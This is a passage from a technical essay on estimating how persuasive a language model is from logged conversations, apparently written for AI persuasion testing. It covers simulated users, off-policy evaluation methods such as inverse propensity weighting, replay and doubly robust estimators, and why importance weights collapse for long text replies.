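Part of the trouble may be how testers describe the user. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* that simulators fill gaps in a description with the habits of a generic user. They simulated a conversation, compared it with the original, rewrote the description to fix the differences, and repeated this ten times. An AI judge's score for how faithfully the simulated user behaved rose from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10.

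Using this method in a persuasion test would require care, because the improved descriptions draw on the conversation that the simulator is meant to reproduce. If that conversation includes a delta, the description may reveal that the poster changed their view, and which argument changed it. In a fair test, the description would have to be based only on what the poster said before the cut.

### When the new reply goes somewhere the log didn't

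*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) is probably the closest existing thing to a good multi-turn replay, though it is for coding assistants. A model extracts from each recorded session what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what prompted each request. A simulated user then uses this information to respond to what the new assistant does. Resending the user's old messages wouldn't work, because a complaint about a mistake makes no sense if the new assistant didn't make it.

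An AI judge rated the simulated replies at 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real user's next reply. The score fell to 44.9 for three consecutive replies. But when Kim and colleagues used the simulator to rank five models, the order matched a public ranking based on real users' sessions for nine of the ten pairs. In *PRISM-X* too, mediocre imitations of individuals produced a good overall ranking.

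The ranking depended, though, on whether users made requests in response to events during the session. GPT-6 Sol came first on tasks where they didn't and fourth out of five on tasks where they did. Original posters react to what they read almost by definition, so a persuasion test would depend heavily on getting such reactions right.

In this design, the simulated user ignores anything the new assistant does that has no counterpart in the recording, and never asks for anything the real user didn't. That rule makes sense for coding, where the user's goal is mostly fixed and a tester can check whether the program works. It works less well for persuasion, because the new model may win with an argument that nobody in the log tried. The simulator would then have to ignore the argument or guess the poster's reaction.

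### Why averages are easier to predict

In a more favourable line of research, researchers use language models to predict the results of whole experiments. Kirk and colleagues cite Hewitt and colleagues (2024), who worked on predicting survey experiments, as one example of using language models as a fast, cheap proxy for human studies. This requires less of a model than a replay does, because a survey experiment reports a message's average effect on a group, so the model doesn't have to predict which members will change their minds.

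Suppose reply A would persuade 30% of people who hold some view and reply B would persuade 20%. A model given only these two figures can rank the replies and estimate the difference between them. But if it has to predict whether a particular person will be persuaded, its most accurate prediction is always no. For reply A, that prediction is right 70% of the time but never identifies anyone who changes their mind.

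Averaging also reduces random error, dividing it by the square root of the number of people. If a simulator's estimate for each person is typically off by 40 points in a random direction, the average over 400 people will typically be off by only 2. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that is the same for everyone, so a simulator that is ten points too easy to persuade will be off by ten points whether it simulates 400 people or 400,000.

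Predicting the results of experiments wouldn't show that a model can stand in for an individual original poster. The predictions would also have the same limits as survey experiments. If the experiments were published, their results may have been in the model's training data.

The ranking of systems can be wrong when the scoring error depends on how a system argues, though not when the error raises every score equally. For example, reply A might persuade people by raising points they hadn't considered. If the simulated posters mark such replies down by 15 points, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest they might, A scores 15% instead of 30% and ranks below B, which still scores 20%. Simulating more posters would only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

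## When does statistical theory allow a new system to be judged from old logs?

An analyst can reuse real people's reactions to the old replies instead of asking raters or language models to stand in for the original poster. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, which means using data collected under one policy to estimate how well a new one would do. A policy is a system's rule for choosing a reply, given the conversation so far.

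The basic method gives the right answer on average if four conditions hold:

1. The analyst knows how likely the old system was to give each reply.
2. The old system had some chance of giving every reply that the new one might give.
3. Nothing unrecorded affected both which reply a person got and whether it worked.
4. People respond to each reply as they did before.

### How reweighting works

Each log entry has a context x (all the information the system had when it replied), a reply a, and an outcome r, which is 1 if the reply won a delta and 0 otherwise. The old system chose reply a in context x with probability old(a | x), which is called the reply's propensity. The new system would choose it with probability new(a | x).

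Let s(x, a) be the chance that reply a wins a delta in context x. The new system's success rate in that context is the sum, over all possible replies, of

new(a | x) × s(x, a)

The analyst can't observe this directly, because the new system never ran. But multiplying and dividing by the propensity leaves the value unchanged:

old(a | x) × [new(a | x) ÷ old(a | x)] × s(x, a)

Summed over replies, this is an average over what the old system really did, with each outcome multiplied by the ratio in square brackets. That ratio is the importance weight, w. With n entries in the log, the estimate is

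estimate = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) ÷ n

This is inverse propensity weighting.

Suppose an old chatbot gave 1,000 replies on a forum like r/ChangeMyView. For each reply, it chose at random whether to cite evidence (80% of the time) or tell a personal story (20%). A new system would tell stories 70% of the time.

| Reply | Times in log | Deltas | Old share | New share | Weight | Weighted deltas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
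| Evidence | 800 | 24 | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 9 |
| Personal story | 200 | 12 | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 42 |

The weighted deltas add up to 51, so the estimate for the new system is 5.1%, compared with a logged average of 3.6%. The new system looks better because stories earned deltas 6% of the time and evidence only 3%.

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because most of it now depends on 12 successful stories. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 390, so the 1,000 replies give roughly the same precision as 390 replies from the new system. The 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points on the 5.1% estimate and about 1.8 points on the 1.5-point improvement, so we can't quite rule out from this log that the new system is no better than the old one.

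The noise gets much worse if the old system rarely gave the replies the new one favours. Suppose the log had only 10 stories among its 1,000 replies. Each story would have a weight of 70. The estimate would be about 0.9% if no story won a delta, 7.9% if one did, and 14.9% if two did. More than half of such logs would have no story that won a delta. The estimates average 5.1% over many logs, so the method is still unbiased, but an analyst with only one log could be far off.

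### What the method assumes

A system that picks its replies at random can record each propensity as it picks, but people on a forum don't record theirs, so these would have to be estimated afterwards. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* that this is essentially the hard problem of building a model that imitates whoever wrote the log.

Propensities can be wrong even when a machine made the choices. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes news editors at MSN who sometimes locked an article in place, overriding the algorithm's choice. Typical systems then log the editors' article with the probability for the algorithm's article. Suppose, similarly, that developers set the old chatbot to tell stories 40% of the time, but a filter replaced half of the stories, chosen at random,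 with evidence. An analyst who trusted the 40% setting would give stories a weight of 1.75 and evidence a weight of 0.5. The resulting estimate of 3.3% would make the new system look worse than the old one.

The second condition, overlap, matters because a reply with a propensity of zero never appears in the log, so reweighting the logged replies cannot estimate its effect. Overlap fails most completely when the logged system always gives the same reply in the same situation. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators for ranking systems fail drastically on such logs.

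A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that affected both the reply and its success. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) illustrate confounding in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* with two treatments for kidney stones, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall success rate only because doctors mostly used it on small stones, which are easier to treat.

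An analyst who didn't know the size of the stones would predict 83% success if every patient got the less invasive procedure. Taking size into account lowers that prediction to about 78% and raises the prediction for surgery to about 83%. Predictions from logged conversations could be wrong in the same way if commenters saved their personal stories for posters who already seemed to be wavering. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) notes that a system that chooses at random, using only information in the log, rules this out by design.

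The last condition is that people respond as they did when the logs were recorded. Agarwal and colleagues saw breaking news shift the interests of MSN's readers all at once, which made older data a poor guide. The new system can also change how people respond. A personal story might work well when one reply in five contains one, but poorly once people see them everywhere. Bottou and colleagues set such reactions aside when they ask how an advertising system would have performed with a different setting, "without incurring user or advertiser reactions".

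This condition applies to the replies as well as the people. The 5.1% estimate is correct only if the new system's stories are as persuasive as the old system's. That assumption is reasonable if the same model writes both and only the mix of replies changes. If a more capable model writes the new stories, the log has no outcomes for them.

### When the new system gives a reply the log doesn't contain

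Suppose the new system asks the poster probing questions half of the time, which the old chatbot never did. It tells stories 35% of the time and cites evidence the other 15%. The two logged types of reply contribute

0.35 × 6% + 0.15 × 3% = 2.55 percentage points

and the log says nothing about the other half of the replies. If none of the questions wins a delta, the new system's success rate is 2.55%, and if all of them do, it is 52.55%. The truth could lie anywhere in between, even before allowing for sampling error.

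Inverse propensity weighting would give 2.55%, as if every question failed. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the method underestimates the new system's result by exactly what the missing replies would have earned. A larger log from the same chatbot would make the 2.55% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the shortfall.

One remedy they consider is to forbid the new system from giving replies that the log doesn't cover. If it couldn't ask questions, the system here would tell stories 70% of the time and cite evidence 30% of the time, and the estimate would again be 5.1%. But that estimate is for a different system from the one the developer wants to release.

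Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, keep the system as it is and report a range instead of a single number. The range from 2.55% to 52.55% assumes only that a success rate lies between 0% and 100%. They narrow such ranges by assuming that similar contexts have similar outcomes. If the old chatbot had asked questions about tax policy but never about pensions, its results on tax would limit what an analyst could plausibly expect on pensions. This assumption doesn't help if the chatbot never asked a question, because there is no result to extend. The analyst would then need an assumption about how questions compare with other kinds of reply.

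Even a wide range can be useful for some decisions. The new system beats the old one's 3.6% if its questions win deltas more than 2.1% of the time, and it stays below a danger threshold of 10% if they win deltas less than 14.9% of the time. An analyst confident that this rate is between 3% and 10% could therefore say that the new system is more persuasive than the old one and below the threshold. The evidence for that confidence would have to come from outside the log.

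### Keeping only the matches

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduces a simpler method, called replay, for evaluating algorithms that choose the main story on Yahoo's front page. Unlike the replays that developers use to test persuasion, it counts only real people's reactions to what they actually saw.

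Yahoo showed some visitors an article picked uniformly at random from those available. To evaluate a new policy, the researchers went through these visits in order and checked which article the policy would have shown. If it was the one the visitor had seen, they kept the visit and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise they discarded the visit. They estimated the new policy's click rate as the share of kept visits with a click.

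This works because the old choices were uniformly random. With K articles available, the random choice matches the new policy's choice with probability 1/K, whoever the visitor is and whichever article the new policy picks. The kept visits are therefore a random sample of all visits, and in each one the visitor saw the article the new policy would have shown. Li and colleagues found that the results closely matched click rates on the live site.

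If the old choices weren't uniform, the sample is skewed. Suppose half of 1,000 forum posts are about personal matters and half are about economics. A new system tells stories on the personal posts and cites evidence on the economic ones. Stories on personal posts win deltas 8% of the time and evidence on economic posts 2%, so the system's true success rate is 5%.

| How the log chose replies | Personal posts kept | Economic posts kept | Expected deltas | Estimate |
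|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories 50%, evidence 50% | 250 | 250 | 25 | 5.0% |
| Stories 20%, evidence 80% | 100 | 400 | 16 | 3.2% |

In the second row, the analyst keeps too many economic posts because the log is full of evidence. Randomly discarding three-quarters of them would correct the balance and the estimate, but leave only 200 of the original 1,000 posts.

Even with a uniform log, the method discards most of the data. Yahoo had about 20 articles available at a time, so the researchers could keep only about 2 million of roughly 40 million logged visits for any one policy.

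Throwing visits away also gives systems that learn as they go less data than they would have live. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that a news story may be active for only a few hours and attracts fewer clicks as it ages. If a system would have had a million visitors during a story's life, this method lets it learn from only about 50,000 of them. A longer log doesn't fix this, since the extra visits involve different stories.

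### Predicting the missing outcomes

Instead of reweighting outcomes, an analyst can use the log to build a model that predicts them. Let m(x, a) be the predicted chance that reply a wins a delta in context x. The estimate for the new system is

outcome-model estimate = average, over logged contexts, of [the sum over replies of new(a | x) × m(x, a)]

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) call this the direct method in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*. It doesn't need propensities, avoids the noise that large weights cause, and gives an estimate even for replies missing from the log. But the estimate depends on the model's predictions, which may be less accurate for replies the old system rarely gave, because the model is trained mostly on replies it gave often. In the first example, suppose the model correctly predicts 3% for evidence but predicts 4% for stories instead of 6%. The estimate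 is then 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 4%, or 3.7%, instead of 5.1%.

The doubly robust estimator uses both methods. It starts with the outcome model's answer, then uses the logged outcomes to correct it:

doubly robust estimate = outcome-model estimate + average of w × (r − m(x, a))

The term in brackets is the model's error on a logged reply. The errors on evidence cancel out, since the model predicted 24 deltas and there were 24. For stories, it predicted 8 and there were 12. The 4 extra deltas, at a weight of 3.5 each, add 14 weighted deltas per 1,000 replies, or 1.4 percentage points. This raises the estimate from 3.7% to the correct 5.1%.

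The method has this name because its estimate is right on average if either the outcome model or the propensities are right. The table shows each method applied to the same log, first with the correct propensities and then with the faulty 40% setting for stories.

| Method | Correct propensities | Faulty propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Outcome model, accurate | 5.1% | 5.1% |
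| Outcome model, too low on stories | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Doubly robust, accurate model | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Doubly robust, model too low on stories | 5.1% | 4.4% |

Dudík and colleagues show that when both are wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it is small if both errors are small.

The doubly robust estimator helps less when successes are rare. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) explain in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* that even a perfect model of clicks barely reduces the noise, because it predicts a tiny probability for everyone while the actual outcomes are 0 or 1. Deltas are also rare, and in the example a perfect outcome model would reduce the standard error only from 1.22 to 1.19 percentage points.

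Double robustness does not protect against a hidden confounder either. If commenters told stories mainly to posters who were already wavering, the outcome model would overestimate how well stories work, and the logged outcomes used to correct it would have the same bias.

### Why rating a new reply isn't off-policy evaluation

OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, like other tests in which a model writes a new reply and someone rates it, uses none of these estimators. It neither weights logged outcomes nor selects cases where the old and new replies match. It most resembles the outcome-model method, with the rater's grade as the prediction. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses the term "direct method" for averaging a language model's scores of new replies. But nobody fitted OpenAI's grades to deltas, so the guarantees for off-policy evaluation don't apply to the test, however many posts or raters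 it uses.

Bottou and colleagues explain that rerunning a log with a new system is valid only if the analyst knows every causal step between the system's choice and the measured result. The analyst knows these steps for a program that labels photographs, since a photo of a cat remains a photo of a cat whatever the program guesses. When the result depends on a person's reaction, some of the steps are unknown. The engineers of an advertising system, for example, know how it picks advertisements but not how people decide to click.

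Testers could turn ratings into a proper estimate by checking them against logged outcomes, but a simple correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose a language model judge gives every reply a 5% chance of winning a delta. Its estimate for the new system is then 5%, which happens to be close to the true 5.1%. On the old log, the judge also predicts 5%, but the real rate was 3.6%. If testers subtract that 1.4-point difference from the judge's estimate for the new system, they get 3.6%, which is much further from the true rate.

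The correction fails because the judge overrates evidence, which is more common in the old log, and underrates stories, which the new system uses more often. Xiang and colleagues show that this kind of correction, called prediction-powered inference, is generally biased when the old and new systems differ, unless the judge's average error is the same for both. Weighting the judge's errors by how often the new system would give each type of reply yields the correct 5.1%.

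Their own method does something similar without needing propensities. It represents the meaning of each reply as a list of numbers, then gives more weight to logged replies that are close in meaning to the new system's replies. This could suit persuasion tests based on forum logs, but it works only if the judge makes similar errors on replies with similar meanings. Singh and colleagues collected pairs of tweets with similar content but very different numbers of likes, which suggests that wording can matter a lot even when the meaning barely changes.

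### A chat log that would meet the conditions

A developer could collect a suitable log by randomising the instructions given to a chatbot rather than its exact words. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) takes this approach to writing personalised text, treating the prompt as the system's choice and learning from users' feedback on the result. For persuasion, the log might work like this:

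1. At the start of a conversation, the system picks one of four instructions at random: cite evidence, tell a personal story, ask probing questions, or discuss the topic neutrally.
2. It immediately records the context, the instruction and the probability of picking it.
3. It follows the same instruction throughout the conversation.
4. After a fixed time, every user answers the same question about their view.

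The neutral instruction provides a comparison group. Without it, the log could show which persuasive style works best, but not how much any style changes minds compared with an ordinary conversation.

The fixed time avoids a bias that Agarwal and colleagues describe, in which choices that get quick reactions look better than those that get slow ones. They also stress recording the context at the moment of the decision, since a user's profile may change before anyone analyses the log.

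The developer can also choose unevenly, for example by using a preferred instruction 80% of the time and picking evenly among all four the other 20%. Every instruction would then have a probability of at least 5%, so no weight could exceed 20. According to Douglas and colleagues, uniform choice is the safest design when the developer knows nothing about the systems to be evaluated or how well each reply works. A developer who knows something can do better by using each option in proportion to the new system's probability of using it times the square root of the option's success rate. In the earlier example, that means using stories roughly 77% of the time, which would reduce the standard error from 1.2 percentage points to 0.7.

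A developer can use one such log to evaluate many policies. Agarwal and colleagues cite a calculation in which the data needed for 21 ordinary live tests could be used to evaluate a billion policies. But to collect the log, the developer first has to run a persuasive system on real people, and avoiding that is the main attraction of offline testing.

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) used a chatbot's logs to estimate how well different policies would perform. They reduced each reply to two choices: which tool to use, if any, and whether to be concise or detailed. They estimated that always using a tool would give the best results overall, but worse results than never using one for people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The study had only seven users, an average of fewer than two for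 each of the four groups it compared. They also had to estimate the propensities from the log, and they don't claim that their figures capture a policy's long-term value.

Even with a well-designed log of this kind, an analyst can evaluate only new ways of choosing among the same instructions, with the same model writing the replies. A new model instructed to tell a personal story would tell different stories, perhaps much better ones. To evaluate the new model, the analyst would have to weight whole texts instead of types of reply, and the old model would almost never have written the texts that the new one would write.

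## What breaks when the logged action is a whole conversation?

Off-policy evaluation works best when a system chooses from a few options. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its options include every text it could write. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^940 possible replies of 200 tokens, and even a huge log contains almost none of them.

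The matching method that Li and colleagues used at Yahoo would discard almost all the logged replies, because it keeps only those that the new model reproduces exactly. Even if a new model had a 95% chance of picking the logged token at every step, it would reproduce a 200-token reply only about once in 28,500 attempts, so a million logged replies would yield about 35 matches.

Importance weighting can use a logged reply that differs from the new model's, as long as the new model could have written it. It also requires propensities, the probabilities with which the original writers chose their replies, but a forum log doesn't record them.

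### How quickly the weights collapse

The weight of a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens:

w = [new(token 1) ÷ old(token 1)] × [new(token 2) ÷ old(token 2)] × … × [new(token 200) ÷ old(token 200)]

The weight w is the product of 200 ratios, one per token, each dividing the new model's probability for that token by the old model's. Each probability depends on the text so far. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, so that the new model typically makes each token about a fifth more or less likely than the old one did. The logarithm of w is the sum of the 200 logarithms, so its variance is 200 × 0.2², or 8.

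A sum of many independent terms roughly follows a normal distribution, and the weights must average 1 if overlap holds. Under those two conditions the average squared weight is e^8, or about 2,981. The effective sample size, as a share of the log, is 1 divided by that number:

share left = e^−8 ≈ 0.034%

A million logged replies then provide about as much information as 335 replies from the new model. The median reply has a weight of about 0.02, while the most heavily weighted replies, roughly one in 430, together make up half of the total weight.

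| Length of reply | Share of the log left | What a million logged replies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 45% | 449,000 |
| 50 tokens | 14% | 135,000 |
| 100 tokens | 1.8% | 18,300 |
| 200 tokens | 0.034% | 335 |
| 400 tokens | 0.00001% | 0.1 |

The last row also describes a conversation in which the system replies twice, with 200 tokens each time. The user's turns don't affect the weight because, given the same conversation so far, a person is equally likely to give a certain answer whichever system wrote the other side, so those probabilities cancel out. But each further reply from the system multiplies the share by another e^−8. To keep the equivalent of 335 conversations, an analyst would need about 3 billion logged conversations with two replies each, or about 9 trillion with three.

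The result depends heavily on how much the models differ. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.2, a 200-token reply leaves 14% of the log, and with 0.4 it leaves almost nothing. Real token ratios also aren't independent. If the new model prefers a certain style, its ratios will tend to shift in the same direction throughout a reply in that style, which leaves even less of the log.

Measurements on real systems look about as bad. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) gave five systems 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They treated one system, a version of Meta's Llama, as the old system and tried to evaluate the others from its log. For the three systems that really differed from it, the effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the log, or about 20 to 35 replies.

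The remaining system was an exact copy of the old one, so its effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect technical causes, such as small differences between the probabilities a model uses when it writes text and those it produces when it scores the finished text.

Long sequences of decisions outside conversation have the same problem. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, compared language models' treatment choices with the records of 500 patients. Even with the ratio at each step capped at 20, the 500 records gave about as much information as two when evaluating an unmodified language model, and one patient carried 63% of the total weight.

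### Why smoothing the weights doesn't rescue the estimate

Engineers face the same difficulty when they train a language model on text from an earlier version of itself. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of a reply's weight grows exponentially with the reply's length. A common remedy is to cap the largest weights, but *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) points out that this adds bias as it reduces noise. In the 200-token example, capping every weight at 20 would remove about half the total weight, all of it from the replies most typical of the new model.

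Another remedy is to replace a reply's weight with the geometric mean of its token ratios. A 200-token reply with a weight of 55 would then get a weight of 1.02. Nearly every reply would count about equally, so the effective sample size would be high, but the estimate would be close to the old system's success rate rather than the new one's.

Landesberg and Narayan ran into a version of this when they used a more careful smoothing method, which raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%. Yet the smoothed weights ranked two systems correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 38% for the raw weights and 50% for guessing. The smoothing evened out the weights without adding any information about replies the old system rarely wrote. Only 19% to 49% of the logged replies, depending on the system being compared, resembled what that system would typically write.

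Doubly robust estimation doesn't solve this problem. Xiang and colleagues show that when overlap is weak, nearly all the weights in a sample are close to zero, so the correction from logged outcomes almost vanishes. If a judge supplied the predictions, the estimate is then essentially the judge's score.

The judge's score did much better in Landesberg and Narayan's test. They had each system write new replies, scored them with a cheap language model, and adjusted the scores using a sample of verdicts from GPT-5. The adjusted scores ordered pairs of systems correctly 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the unadjusted scores.

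That is encouraging for replays that score new text, but the "true" outcome here was GPT-5's rating of each reply's quality, so the test shows that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's ratings, not whether a person changes their mind. The cheap judge was also much better at ranking systems than at estimating their scores. In 50 repeated runs, the 95% confidence intervals from its unadjusted scores never contained the right value. Even the adjusted scores were too high by 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a deliberately unhelpful system, though it still ranked last.

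### Replies the old system would never write

A language model usually gives every token at least a tiny probability, so two models may overlap in theory. In practice, a reply with a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing will almost certainly be missing from the log, just as an impossible reply would be.

Sachdeva and colleagues offer a way to check how much is missing. They prove that the expected average weight in the log is 1 minus the share of the new system's replies that the old one could never give. In the earlier example, where the new chatbot asks probing questions half of the time and the old one never did, the weights average 0.5. An analyst can tell from that average that half of the new system's behaviour is missing, without listing the missing replies.

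The size and even the direction of the resulting bias depend on how the analyst scores the outcomes. Reweighting in effect gives every missing reply a score of 0, which is why the earlier estimate of 2.55% treated every question as a failure. If the analyst instead scores a delta as 0 and no delta as −1, every question counts as a success, and the same log and system give an estimate of −0.4745, which corresponds to a success rate of 52.55%.

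Besides forbidding the missing replies, Sachdeva and colleagues consider two remedies:

- **Fill in the missing outcomes.** The analyst can assume the worst possible result or use a model's predictions. With predictions, the remaining bias is the model's average error on the missing replies, weighted by how often the new system would give them.
- **Limit the choice of systems.** The developer considers only systems that rarely give replies the log lacks, for example no more than 5% of the time.

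The researchers tested the remedies on image-classification and credit-card fraud data, after removing some options from the logs. Forbidding the missing options did poorly, probably because the best option was often among them. Using predictions worked well until the researchers gave the predictive model less information. Limiting the choice of systems worked well throughout, and they prefer this remedy.

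But they were trying to find a good system to deploy. A persuasion tester usually has a particular model to assess, and it doesn't help to learn that a more conservative one would have been easier to evaluate. To be cautious, a developer choosing a product can assume that replies missing from the log would fail, but someone checking for danger would have to assume that they would succeed. If almost all of a new model's replies are missing, assuming success puts its possible success rate at nearly 100%, however persuasive it really is.

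### Grouping similar replies

Since exact texts almost never recur, an analyst can compare features of the replies instead. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, describe each option by an embedding, a list of features such as a product's category and price. The weight becomes

w = (how often the new system gives replies with these features) ÷ (how often the old system did)

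This can work even if the new system's exact replies never appear in the log, as long as the old system sometimes gave replies with the same features and those features account for the reply's entire effect on the outcome. The second condition means that any two replies with the same features would be equally persuasive to the same person.

Persuasive replies could easily break the second requirement. The earlier chatbot told personal stories in 20% of its replies, which succeeded 6% of the time, and cited evidence in the other 80%, which succeeded 3% of the time. Suppose half of its stories matched the poster's situation and won deltas 10% of the time, while the generic half won them 2% of the time. The new model tells stories in 70% of its replies, and 90% of those stories match. Its stories therefore succeed 9.2% of the time, and its overall success rate is 7.3%. An analyst whose only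 feature is "story or evidence" would still estimate 5.1%, because they would assume that stories succeed 6% of the time.

Saito and Joachims give a formula for this bias. With two kinds of reply, a and b, inside one group, it comes to

bias = (group's share of the log) × (a's share of the group) × (b's share of the group) × (a's success rate − b's) × (b's weight − a's)

Here a is a matching story, with a weight of 6.3, and b is a generic one, with a weight of 0.7. The bias is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 percentage points × (−5.6), or −2.24 points, which is exactly the gap between 5.1% and the true rate. The error is large when replies in the same group differ a lot in their effect and the new system favours the more effective ones, as a more persuasive model probably would.

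Adding "matches the poster's situation" as a feature would remove the bias in this example. But it would also make the weights more uneven, reducing the effective sample size of a 1,000-reply log from about 390 to about 240. With enough features to capture everything that makes a reply persuasive, nearly every reply would be in its own group, and the original problem would return.

Saito and Joachims found that leaving out some relevant features can make their method's estimates more accurate. In a simulation with 20 relevant features, the estimates were most accurate with four withheld. With 5,000 options, the method's mean squared error was about a twelfth of ordinary weighting's. On real data from an online fashion shop with 240 items, the method beat ordinary weighting in about 80% of runs when an algorithm chose the features. Without the algorithm, the two did about equally well.

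Other researchers have tried to relax the requirements. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, call it unrealistic to assume that features carry the whole effect, and propose an estimator that needs a weaker assumption. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes features from a model trained to predict the logged outcomes, so nobody has to choose them by hand. For persuasion, though, such a model could learn only about qualities that varied in the logged replies, so it couldn't learn whether a tactic matters if no logged reply used it.

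*Text-Transport* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) applies weighting to text. It uses data from experiments in which researchers showed people texts at random to estimate how readers would respond to a different collection of texts. One version trains a classifier to tell which collection a text came from. If the two collections are the same size and the classifier gives a text an 80% chance of coming from the new one, the text's weight is 80 ÷ 20, or 4. The classifier needs only samples from each collection, so this version avoids the problem of unknown propensities.

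The method worked very well on product reviews with partly simulated responses. On harder data, including hateful comments from Reddit and the social network Gab, its estimates moved in the right direction but didn't always reach the true average. When a language model, GPT-3, estimated the probability of each text instead, the error on the hateful comments was more than three times the classifier's, because slight differences between tiny probabilities produced large differences in the weights.

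This approach would work less well on forum logs for two reasons. Nobody assigned comments to posters at random, so a hidden confounder could remain. And if a classifier can easily tell human comments from a new model's, nearly every human comment will get a weight close to zero. The comments that keep some weight will be those that look machine-written, perhaps because of their formatting or vocabulary, even if those features have nothing to do with persuasion. Lin and colleagues also studied judgements about a text, such as whether it was helpful or hateful, rather than changes in the reader's own views.

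### When the person's next turn answers something else

Unlike a replay that continues past the first new reply, reweighting whole conversations at least keeps each person's answer paired with the reply that prompted it.

In the thread about teachers' pay, the poster answers the objection about supply and demand by mentioning military pay. Suppose a new model instead asks whether the poster's own school had trouble finding physics teachers. If the tester then inserts the logged answer, the poster appears to ignore the question and bring up the military. The model must continue a conversation that no person would have had. Any delta later in the log was awarded for arguments that the new model didn't make.

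Benchmarks for booking assistants have long used conversations of this kind. The standard test on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about finding hotels, restaurants and the like, takes the user's turns from the log and the assistant's turns from the system under test. A program then checks whether the assistant supplied everything the user had asked for. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) compared these scores with the results when paid participants talked to the same systems, using 400 conversations per system.

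| System | Success with logged user turns | Success with live participants | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 67.2% | 90.8% | 52.5 |
| LAVA+PLAS | 73.4% | 63.0% | 51.8 |
| HDSA | 74.5% | 55.3% | 49.0 |
| LAVA | 94.8% | 63.3% | 49.0 |

The system that scored lowest on the logged test had by far the highest success rate with people. Across the four systems, the two success rates had a correlation of −0.46. LAVA scored very high on the logged test because its developers had trained it to do well there, but the other three systems also ranked in exactly the reverse order with people.

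With only four systems, the correlation could easily be a coincidence, and mismatched turns may not be the only cause. In the live test, every system except AuGPT relied on a separate program to track what the user wanted, and on test data that program got the full list right only about half the time. AuGPT had also learned from far more text. Still, a developer who ranked the systems by the log would have rejected the best one.

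The last column shows Lubis and colleagues' proposed replacement, a "critic" model that learns from the log to predict how a conversation will end. To score a new system, the critic takes a real conversation up to some point, replaces only the next reply with the new system's, and predicts the eventual outcome, so it never treats a logged answer as a response to a different message. Its scores had a correlation of 0.755 with live success, and it ranked AuGPT first. But its scores for the four systems span less than four points, while their live success rates span more than 35, so the scores show little about how much better AuGPT is. Scores from a simulated user had a higher correlation with live success, 0.99, though it is far easier to simulate someone booking a hotel than someone changing their mind.

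Some analysts, including Ozolcer and Bae in their health-coaching study, avoid both mismatched turns and multiplied weights by treating each turn as a separate decision. The estimate then describes what would happen if the new system took over for one turn in conversations that the old system had shaped. It doesn't capture whether the new system would have won the user's trust by the third turn or bored them into leaving by the second.

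### ENIGMA

The most promising results for judging conversations from logs come from ENIGMA, a method that Jiang and colleagues developed for chatbots. It works roughly as follows:

1. People talk to a set of existing chatbots and score each conversation.
2. The new chatbot writes a reply at each point in the logged conversations, but nobody responds to it.
3. A language model estimates how much more or less often the new chatbot would reach each logged point and give the logged reply than the existing chatbots did. It learns these ratios by making them consistent from one turn to the next, so that the conversations arriving at a turn are the ones that left the turn before.
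4. The new chatbot's estimated score is the average of people's scores, weighted by these ratios.

ENIGMA doesn't need the old chatbots' propensities and doesn't multiply token probabilities. It starts from a pretrained language model, so it can also generalize from one reply to others with similar meanings.

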